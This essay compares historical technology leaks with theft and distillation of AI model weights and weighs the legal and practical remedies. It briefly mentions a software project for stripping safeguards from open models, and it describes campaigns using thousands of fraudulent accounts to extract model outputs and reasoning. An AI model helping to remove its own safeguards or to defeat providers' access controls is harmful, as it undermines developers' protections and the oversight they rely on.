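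A Soviet trade agency approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which put the agency in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a weapons company owned by the Norwegian state, agreed to supply the computers that guided them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which let them carve complicated curves, but COCOM allowed exports of machines with no more than two. Both companies told their governments that they were selling two-axis equipment for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Officials had only the paperwork to check and approved the exports, but the machines went to a shipyard instead.

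King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a further sale in 1983 of four five-axis propeller machines for $10.7 million, which Toshiba Machine passed off as drilling machines. Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988) reports that the Norwegian police found Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union more than 100 control systems since 1974. Most of these could control three axes, one more than the rules allowed, and improved Soviet technology very little. Wicken attributes the serious violations partly to the finances of Kongsberg's computer division, which was close to bankruptcy and needed every order. Many European engineers also regarded the rules as a way of protecting American industry.

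According to the most common account, the case came to light through Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, who lost his job, demanded money for his silence and, when nobody paid, wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from other clues. In either case, nobody acted for another year. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, records that Japan denied the allegations in 1986 and rejected a second American approach that December, relying on information from Toshiba, the accused company. According to Wrubel, managers at Toshiba Machine had meanwhile burned incriminating documents.

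Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, and Japan followed once the story reached the American press that spring. By then the Soviet shipyard had been using the machines for about three years.

The criminal penalties were slight. The time limit for prosecuting the export of the machines themselves had passed, according to TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies* (2026), so Japanese prosecutors had to rely on later shipments. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave two employees suspended prison sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000. Norway charged a manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities.

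The administrative measures hurt more. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost it over $100 million in exports. If the company had known this in advance, and earned the same margin on all its sales, the $28 million from the two deals would have been worth the risk if the chance of being caught was below 28 per cent. Kongsberg's 13 years of undetected sales suggest the chance was well below that. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and ended all support for equipment already delivered. Japan likewise stopped Toshiba Machine from sending spare parts or servicing its machines.

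Ending support was the only measure that acted on the machines themselves. It could not stop a working machine, but a factory that relies on foreign parts and software will eventually have trouble. Ending support would not have the same effect on someone who steals a model's weights, because weights need no spare parts.

The US Congress wanted to punish Toshiba as a whole, and the Senate voted to ban all its products from the United States for at least two years. American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. Apple, for example, bought a printer from Toshiba that it could not get elsewhere. The Reagan administration also objected, arguing that other countries would cooperate less on export controls if the United States punished their companies on its own. In August 1988 Congress settled for a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading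 company, while the two parent companies lost only US government contracts. Large AI companies also have many customers, who may likewise oppose broad sanctions against them.

The most lasting result was probably in licensing. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and promised to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. The National Academies explain that its trade ministry, which could previously restrict exports only for economic reasons, also gained the power to restrict them for international security. Norway, which had only six officials doing this work, planned to hire more and proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. A longer limit would be just as useful in cases involving stolen weights, since a developer may take years to discover the theft.

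### How much quieter were the submarines?

A quieter propeller makes a submarine harder to find. American politicians claimed that the machine tools had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. One Pentagon official told reporters that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a sound method for estimating the cost.

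Wicken's experts were more sceptical. A submarine's noise also comes from its engines and from water flowing over its hull, and the engines were probably the main source. Soviet industry could already make quiet propellers by finishing them by hand, and American shipyards still did much of this work the same way. On this view, the machines mainly let the Soviet Union make more good propellers, faster, which still mattered because it had about 300 submarines to improve. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, described the Soviet advances as "by and large not stolen or bought", but made an exception for production technology.

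The dates support the sceptics to some extent. Three new classes of Soviet attack submarine appeared in 1984 and 1985, just after the machines arrived, so engineers must have designed those submarines earlier. Nevertheless, some later naval historians credit the machines with making possible the curved propeller blades that removed a telltale part of the noise. The John Walker spy ring may have been more important than the machines, because it gave the Soviet navy a reason to care about noise by revealing how easily the US Navy could track its submarines.

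People inside the US government could use whichever estimate suited them. The CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines, while some in Congress used them against Japan in a quarrel over trade. The Harvard Kennedy School's teaching case on the affair also describes how widely officials' conclusions about the sale differed. A court estimating the harm from a stolen model will probably hear similar estimates from people with similar interests. This is a practical reason to base damages on something easier to measure, such as a licence fee, even if it understates the harm.

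### Publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb

*United States v. The Progressive* tested whether a court could keep a weapon design from the public. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy argued that such information was secret by law no matter who had produced it. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication because he feared that wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war.

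The order against *The Progressive* did not bind Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had followed the dispute. He put much the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order against one newspaper, but another, in Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

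The injunction held for six months, and the lawsuit helped provoke the disclosure that ended it. An injunction over weights could last longer. Hansen reconstructed the idea from public facts, but nobody can reconstruct billions of trained numbers that way, so another publisher would need a copy of the file. While only one person has it, an order against him keeps the weights from everyone else, provided he obeys.

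But an injunction over weights matters much more than one over bomb designs. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of what Morland or Hansen wrote. Anyone who tried would first have needed an atomic bomb to set it off, along with materials that few states can make. Anyone who downloads published weights has the working product and needs only suitable computers to run it.

### What a thief of weights still needs

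| Leak | Interval before authorities acted effectively | What the recipient still needed | What the response achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | About 9 years (1941–1950) | Uranium, reactors, plutonium | Exposed other spies |
| Khan | About 28 years (1975–2003) | Thousands of centrifuges, special metals, skilled staff | Ended Libya's programme but not Iran's |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | About 4 years (1983–1987) | Propeller designs, servicing, spare parts | Cut off support and tightened licensing |

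Western governments could still prevent a Libyan bomb 28 years after Khan's theft because Libya was still buying equipment. Each purchase gave them another chance to detect the weapons program, and a shipload of centrifuge parts is hard to explain innocently. Economists and regulators use the term "choke point" for a stage like this, where many activities depend on a few suppliers.

With weights, nearly all of this delay disappears, because a holder needs little besides chips and power. Someone who has already rented a suitable machine could start using a stolen model the day they get it. The authorities might have only hours to act, compared with the years they had with Khan's customers.

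Skill is also a smaller obstacle with model weights than with weapon designs. A leading developer may not have published how its model is built, so an outsider with only the weights would have to work out how to run them. But a few good engineers could do this, and an insider can take the code as well. By contrast, Libya had the drawings, the money and the sellers' help, and still could not make its centrifuges work on any useful scale. Skill matters more if the thief wants to improve the model. Soviet physicists were good enough to design a better bomb within two years of copying one. A rival AI company may be able to do the equivalent, but a criminal group probably can't.

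Limits on computing, the remaining choke point, can restrict commercial use and large-scale misuse of a stolen model much better than they can restrict private use. Suppose a machine with eight processors can serve 100 people at once. A company that wants to serve 100,000 people at once needs 8,000 processors, an order that a chip supplier or a regulator might well ask about. A criminal who wants the model's help in breaking into computers needs only the one machine with eight processors.

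Even a short delay can be useful when a model is stolen, because its commercial edge lasts only about a year. A chip shortage that delays the thief by six months could halve the model's value to the thief. By contrast, the year or two that Fuchs may have saved the Soviet Union made little difference to a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades, since a bomb design from 1945 still works. If the danger is that the stolen model can find flaws in software, a six-month delay will help only if the software's owners use the time to fix those flaws.

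Like milling machines, chips have many legitimate buyers, which also makes them harder to police than centrifuge parts. Japanese officials believed Toshiba Machine when it claimed to be selling two-axis equipment to a power company, and a customer who rents processors to run a stolen model can just as easily claim to be running a legal one. A supplier that wants to check will have to look at what customers do with the processors after they sign the form.

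## Case histories: files that spread after a leak

Leaked software is a closer match for leaked weights than any weapon design, because a program works as soon as somebody installs it, while someone who steals centrifuge drawings still has to build the centrifuges. Governments and owners have tried prosecutions, injunctions, takedown notices and emergency repairs against such files since the early 1990s, and a few AI developers have dealt with leaks of their own models since 2022.

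### PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that encrypts email so strongly that even governments would struggle to read it. He gave it to friends, and one of them uploaded it to American bulletin boards and discussion groups. People abroad had it within days. At the time, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence.

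The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in early 1993, when people around the world were already using PGP. It was unclear whether putting a file on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, and Zimmermann had not uploaded PGP himself. On 11 January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and gave no reason. The investigation may have frightened other programmers, but it did not make PGP harder to get.

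Supporters also found a lawful way to export it. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. (Nobody will do this with a large model. Printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take about a billion pages.)

The export rules had much more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of its messages in about eight days using his institute's spare computers. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, although anyone who knew about PGP could have strong encryption for free. American companies complained that the rules cost them sales and achieved nothing. By 1999 researchers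 at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder rules in late 1996, and in January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits. It was also at risk of losing in court. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the new rules came out before the rehearing. An essay in Lawfare argues that these cases should not protect model weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights are only instructions for a machine. Nobody could read weights printed out on a billion pages, which seems to support that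 view.

Inside the United States, a patent did more than the criminal investigation to control PGP. The program used an encryption method patented by RSA Data Security's founders, and the company objected. The dispute led to two lawful versions, a free one from MIT for non-commercial use and a paid one from ViaCrypt, which had a licence. Hobbyists could ignore the patent at little risk, but banks could not, so they bought the paid version.

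### DeCSS

Film studios encrypt DVDs with a method called CSS, and makers of DVD players must sign a licence to get the keys. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He and two collaborators had worked out the method from a software player whose maker had left its key unprotected. Hundreds of websites had copies within about three months.

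The studios and the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, sued under different legal theories. On 27 December, the association sued Andrew Bunner and dozens of other people in California for posting DeCSS, arguing that they had disclosed its trade secret. The program had been online for nearly twelve weeks by then. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000, reasoning that refusing one would encourage thieves to post secrets as widely and quickly as possible. The association's lawyers then mistakenly filed the secret code in the public court record and had to ask the judge to seal it.

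The case spent four years in the California courts. An appeals court overturned the injunction in 2001 because it restrained speech. The state supreme court disagreed in 2003, holding that an injunction could be constitutional if Bunner had violated trade-secret law, and sent the case back. In February 2004 the appeals court decided that he probably had not. It found that so many people had the program when the association sued that CSS was no longer secret, and that there was little evidence that Bunner, who had found the program online, should have known that anyone had obtained it improperly. The court also saw no reason to extend the injunction to cancel a head start, because Bunner was not a competitor and had gained no lead.

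In New York, eight studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine, and its publisher Eric Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. After a preliminary order in January 2000, the magazine removed the DeCSS program but linked to hundreds of other sites that had it. That August, Judge Lewis Kaplan banned both the posting and the linking. He admitted that he was troubled by issuing an injunction after the program had already spread, but he thought that refusing one would reward defendants for encouraging other people to make copies. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2001. It accepted that code is speech, but found that the law regulated what the program did.

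The studios won in New York because the DMCA does not require the tool to be secret. Congress could take the same approach to fill the gap in trade-secret law that leaves later downloaders free to use published weights. It could forbid companies to sell or host a model they know was stolen, even if the model has become public. Such a law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and the New York decision suggests that it might if it covered running the model for customers and did not apply to journalists.

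Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen in 2002. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December, mainly because he had the right to watch films he had bought. Neither the New York ban nor the first California order had got rid of the program by then. People had printed it on T-shirts and found a prime number that encoded it. French programmers later wrote a replacement, libdvdcss, which anyone can still download.

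Companies had less freedom to distribute software that decrypts DVDs. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold software that let customers copy their DVDs. In February 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to stop, and it closed that August. Many versions of the free operating system Linux still leave out libdvdcss, a library that decrypts DVDs, to avoid lawsuits. Users who want to play DVDs have to install it themselves, which takes a few minutes.

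### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it had apparently taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first batch included a tool that exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewalls. Cisco did not know about the flaw, so its customers had no fix available when attackers got the tool.

Microsoft's customers were luckier because, according to *The Washington Post*, the NSA warned the company about a flaw in Windows that the agency had been exploiting for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue.

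| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins |

WannaCry was a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The patch had been available for 59 days, and computers that had it were protected against EternalBlue. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, although the health service's computer agency had told them in March and again in April to install the patch. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking.

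The patch protected computers without anyone having to find the thief or the file. EternalBlue is still easy to download, but it does not work on updated computers. NotPetya was harder to stop because it also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so one unpatched computer could spread it to patched ones on the same network. It cost companies such as the shipping line Maersk hundreds of millions of dollars. If the NSA had warned Microsoft when the Shadow Brokers first appeared, customers might have had several more months to install the patch.

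No court has publicly convicted anyone of the leak. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home a huge number of secret files and received nine years in prison in 2019 for keeping them. Prosecutors never charged him with passing them to the group. US prosecutors have charged North Koreans over WannaCry but have not been able to arrest them.

If someone steals a model that is good at hacking, the developer can use the same remedy, but it is harder to apply because EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which one patch could fix, while a model can keep finding new ones. The developer still has the original model and can look for those flaws too, with more computing power than most thieves have. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Mythos to find flaws, before any copy was known to have leaked. After a theft, the developer should quickly give the same access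 to as many software owners as it can, and it would have to tell them why. The owners would still have to install the repairs, and many English hospitals had not installed the EternalBlue patch after 59 days.

Patching works less well for other kinds of misuse. Nobody can patch people against fraud, and preparing for a biological attack takes years.

### NovelAI

In early October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, had just launched a generator of anime-style images. On 6 October an intruder broke into its code repositories, and people were soon sharing the stolen model weights over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. BitTorrent has no central copy for a court to remove, so a file remains available as long as anyone keeps sharing it.

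NovelAI confirmed the break-in but described the loss as software and source code. This may explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote three years later that they knew of no confirmed theft of model weights. It may also matter that their report concerns general-purpose models, and that NovelAI had adapted its image generator from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. Still, it is hard not to call this a theft of weights.

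No arrest or lawsuit over the theft has become public. Hobbyists blended the stolen weights with those of other image models and gave the results new names. Many popular models of the next year probably contained some of NovelAI's work. A list of files to delete is not much use once people have mixed a model into dozens of others. NovelAI kept its subscribers and trained better models, and the stolen file gave no access to those.

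### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. The company let approved researchers download the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reports more than 100,000 requests for access. If close to that many people received the weights, a leak was close to certain. Somebody posted them on BitTorrent about a week after the announcement.

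The leaker had accidentally included in the leak the personal download link Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, a programmer (shawwn on GitHub), noticed that the link still worked and published a short script that fetched all 219 gigabytes from Meta's own servers in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by BitTorrent. Meta closed the link a couple of hours later. By then Presser had put a copy on a commercial storage service, and he changed one line of his script to download from there. Meta could presumably identify the leaker from the link, but no public action against that person followed.

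The model was also cheap to run. One user told Presser that he had the largest version working on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

Meta then sent a takedown notice. Under the DMCA, a website is not liable for its users' copyright infringements if it removes material when the owner complains. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says that keeping this protection is important to the company, so GitHub has good reason to comply without first deciding who is right. The owner can get a page removed in a day or so without going to court.

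In its notice of 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository and claimed that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub disabled all 403. But these repositories offered the script, while the weights were on other companies' servers and on the computers of everyone who had already run it. Even if each of the 403 owners had been 99 per cent likely to delete the weights when asked, the chance that no copy survived would have been below 2 per cent.

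The takedown didn't last, either. Takedown notices for weights depend to some extent on nobody objecting, because a user who disagrees can send a counter-notice. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the material then comes back after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the user replied that copyright did not protect the material, GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. Meta had little to gain from suing, because a lawsuit could not have recalled the model and might have led to a ruling that weights have no copyright, which would have made every later notice useless.

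Four months after the leak, *LLaMA model* (2023), a guide for people who run models at home, still recommended downloading copies of all four sizes from Hugging Face.

In a letter of 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak and how it had tracked the copies since, including any takedown notices (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping its models on its own servers and giving researchers access there. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak. Their evidence of danger, modest by today's standards, was that LLaMA would write a message in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused.

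Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and for most commercial use. Axios notes that the model's terms forbid uses such as fraud and harassment, though Meta cannot see what people do on their own machines. The leak may not have forced the release, since Meta already favoured open models and may have planned it anyway. But Llama 2 made the leaked files nearly worthless, because anyone could now lawfully download a better model for free.

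### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Testers noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only over the internet. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2.

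Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution, but he did not ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Users kept the model, converted it back to a less compressed format and combined it with other models.

This was probably a sensible response. A takedown would have annoyed the programmers Mistral wanted as customers and would not have removed the copies they already had. The leak also advertised Mistral, which released a stronger model, Mistral Large, within a month. A developer can safely be this relaxed only if the leaked model is out of date and harmless. Mistral also knew which customer was responsible, and could have ended that contract or claimed damages without announcing it.

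### Leaks and supposed leaks in 2026

In the best-known AI leak of 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant (Nolan, 2026). On 31 March the company published an update that accidentally included a file of about 60 megabytes, from which anyone could reconstruct the code (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Copies spread on GitHub within hours.

Anthropic sent a takedown notice the same day, more than two weeks faster than Meta had. Ars Technica reports that the notice listed one repository and nearly 100 copies, but GitHub disabled about 8,100. GitHub removes an entire network of more than 100 linked repositories if the sender alleges that most of them infringe, a rule it had also applied to LLaMA. This time the network included many lawful copies of files that Anthropic had published, which GitHub later restored. The faster notice may have reduced casual copying, but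 the leaked code continued to spread, and thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost access.

Some supposed leaks may not be leaks. By 1 November, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 was claiming in *numbat* to offer an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The whole file would be 7.72 terabytes in 772 pieces, about five times the size of Kimi K3. The uploader listed the first piece and promised the rest. Burner22 said the model was real and, as proof, pointed out that the file sizes add up and the numbers decode correctly, but both would also be true of random numbers saved in the right format. The name "numbat" supposedly appears in the leaked Claude Code files, where any hoaxer could have found it.

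There is no good reason to believe that the file contains the developer's real weights, but the page had recorded 5,846 downloads in a month. A developer that sends a copyright notice has to state a good-faith belief that the material is its own, which would tell everybody that the weights were genuine. If it does nothing, people can go on downloading what might be its model. It could instead complain that the uploader is misusing its name, which would be true whether or not the weights were genuine.

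### Keeping leaked files out of lawful products

| Leak | Speed of spread | First legal step | Effect on availability | Effect on commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1991 | Abroad within days | Criminal investigation after nearly two years | None visible | Export rules kept strong encryption out of many products until about 2000 |
| DeCSS, 1999 | Hundreds of sites in about three months | Lawsuits after nearly twelve weeks | Moved to other sites | Courts stopped sales of copying software |
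| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Global attack 28 days after EternalBlue's release | No public case against the leakers | None | Little lawful use to restrict |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Within days | None known | None | Hobbyists mixed it into other models |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Within hours of the first upload | Takedown notice after 17 days | 403 repositories disabled, at least one restored | Companies trained or waited for licensed models |
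| Miqu, 2024 | Within days | None; the owner suggested attribution | None | No licence for businesses |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Within hours | Takedown notice the same day | About 8,100 repositories disabled, many restored | Not yet clear |

In every case, the files remained available despite enforcement. Presser made a version of the argument that owners should therefore not bother with enforcement in 2023, writing that determined hackers could get LLaMA anyway. But he also warned readers not to be surprised by a visit from Facebook's lawyers if they started charging people to use the model.

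Businesses seem to have taken that threat seriously. In May 2023, when anyone could easily download LLaMA, the start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B and advertised it as "Licensed for commercial use (unlike LLaMA)". According to The Decoder, training it took nine and a half days and cost nearly $200,000, for a model that roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. MosaicML would have had little reason to spend that money if companies had felt free to use the leaked file. It also wanted to promote the training service it sold, but its advertising still assumed that customers cared about the licence.

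The group that built Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, at first avoided distributing Meta's model. It published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original separately. Anyone with the leaked copy could still reconstruct Vicuna in minutes by adding the differences to it.

Some of this restraint came from the licence, which would have bound approved users even without the leak. Restraint also cost companies little, because they could replace the small LLaMA for $200,000, or for nothing if they waited until July. A leaked frontier model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company with no lawful equivalent, and its directors might decide to take the risk. Legal threats work best alongside lawful alternatives, because a company with access to a decent licensed model has less to gain from a stolen one.

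Legal notices can still work years later against people who can be identified and located. In May 2026 Heretic, a free software project for stripping safeguards from open models, withdrew all its versions of Llama after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. That article summarises the project's Reddit post. Meta had published the Llama weights itself, so the notice can only have concerned what people may do with them. The withdrawal presumably did not affect copies that other people held.

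If a closed model leaks, keeping it out of lawful products would protect most of the developer's revenue. Large customers want support, insurance and a supplier they can sue, so they are unlikely to buy from someone selling a file of doubtful origin. This protection is weaker in countries whose courts will not enforce the developer's rights, and it does not cover a company that uses the model privately. It also does not reduce the danger from criminals, who will use leaked files without a licence, as WannaCry's makers did.

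## Observation: the 2026 measures against distillation and remote computing

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, drew the strongest government response of any form of copying in 2026. The collected answers are as hard to recall as stolen weights. If an average exchange with a model takes up eight kilobytes of text, 23 million exchanges fit on a memory stick. A developer who trains a model on them can then publish its weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, and anyone can download what the model learned.

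The US government responded by threatening to sanction the companies responsible. American labs also made their models harder to distil, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. These denial measures make copying harder even for companies that don't believe the threat of sanctions, which works only if they do. The events of 2026 therefore allow a rough comparison of threats and denial.

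### The campaigns and the accusations

Three American companies described the problem in February. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was still distilling its models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

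Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a lab has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are behaving alike. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

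These figures come from companies that would like protection from Chinese rivals, and outsiders cannot check them. Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 of them, including papers, patents and job notices. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Projects this small show how few answers a developer may need to improve a particular skill, though they don't confirm the numbers in Anthropic's accusation.

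Distillation is not illegal in itself, and companies elsewhere use it too. The American labs complain that those who distilled their models broke the terms of service, which restrict using the answers to build competing models, and lied about who they were.

On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the office promised to share information with the labs, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the perpetrators accountable. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and sent Beijing a formal message.

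Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning that named six firms. China denied the accusations and threatened countermeasures. It has the means to retaliate, since it refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted their export during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

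The accusations do not seem to have stopped the practice. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, nearly seven times its February figure. The new count may cover a longer period, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising Moonshot's accounts, but there is little sign in these numbers that Moonshot was deterred.

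### The proposed penalties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would create a staged process for penalising the accused companies. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of state would have to determine which foreign companies had extracted abilities from closed American models, and which had sold them the accounts they used. The State Department would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days, a committee of government departments would decide by majority vote whether to add companies to the Entity List. The vote could include affiliates linked by at least 50 per cent ownership, so a lab could not avoid listing simply by working through a subsidiary.

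The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to block a company's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. This would freeze any of the company's money or other property that is in the United States or held by an American abroad, and bar Americans from dealing in it.

The bill defines an attack as querying a model in breach of the owner's access controls or terms in order to train another model. Investigators may infer this purpose from the pattern of queries, such as when many accounts act together or their activity tracks the development of a rival model. The bill sets no minimum number of queries.

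As introduced, the bill seems to let labs avoid being listed for past campaigns. Under a literal reading, the committee would vote only on companies that extract abilities after the government finishes its assessment, although the president could also block property over earlier campaigns. Listing Moonshot would not remove anything from Kimi K3, and a lab that expects the same penalty whatever it does next has little reason to stop. American developers may still find the bill too generous to labs with past campaigns.

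The bill probably would not cover someone who steals the weights themselves, because its definition depends on the taker's queries to the model, and a hacker can copy the file without making any. The government could still use the 2023 law that allows sanctions on foreigners who benefit from stolen trade secrets.

Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill on 5 August, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. It would direct the government to publicly identify the foreign companies, and authorise the Commerce Department to impose export controls and the Treasury to impose financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). One of the four, Tim Scott, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, so the bill has a better chance of a hearing than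 most.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, and Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill that the House had passed by mid-October with a Senate version that had only come out of committee. The Senate would still have to agree to anything the House included.

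The Commerce Department also does not appear to have put any lab on the Entity List for distillation, though it could do so without a new law. Z.AI, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

Z.AI's record suggests that listing alone is a fairly mild penalty for an AI lab. The company has continued to release competitive models for nearly two years. Until this November, listing did not clearly prevent it from renting time on American chips owned by others in a third country. Blocking a lab's property would hurt it more, especially if it collects payments from foreign customers.

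### The argument over sanctions

A Just Security essay argues that Chinese labs gain a lot from distillation and have faced almost no consequences for it, and that private defences alone cannot change this. It recommends that the government first put the responsible labs on the Entity List, then impose limited financial measures, and finally block all their property. It also recommends pursuing the firms that sell access through false accounts.

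The essay favors letting the president decide whether to impose penalties over requiring him to do so. The government can then withhold penalties if a lab stops its campaign and makes verifiable commitments. Like marginal deterrence, this discretion leaves the lab with something to lose. However, the commitments would be only partly verifiable. American labs can look for new suspicious accounts, but they can't tell whether a Chinese lab has deleted the answers it already has.

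Discretion also makes it easier for the government to do nothing. It may want something else from China, and AsiaOne's report came out on the eve of a summit in Shenzhen where Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to meet. Just Security concedes that sceptics have good reason to doubt that Washington will act, given its poor record on Chinese theft of intellectual property, but argues that a compulsory assessment and a public list would let Congress see which companies the government had identified and then taken no action against. That would embarrass a reluctant administration, though it might not be enough to make it act.

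Industry groups object to the burden on American companies. If a lab went on the Entity List, cloud providers would have to screen their customers for the lab and its affiliates. Blocking the lab's property would be a greater burden, because it could disrupt payments and hosting and raise difficult questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Just Security accepts these concerns and suggests that the government issue general licences for harmless dealings and give companies time to wind down the rest. This would help a company with one known Chinese supplier more than a cloud provider with thousands of anonymous customers.

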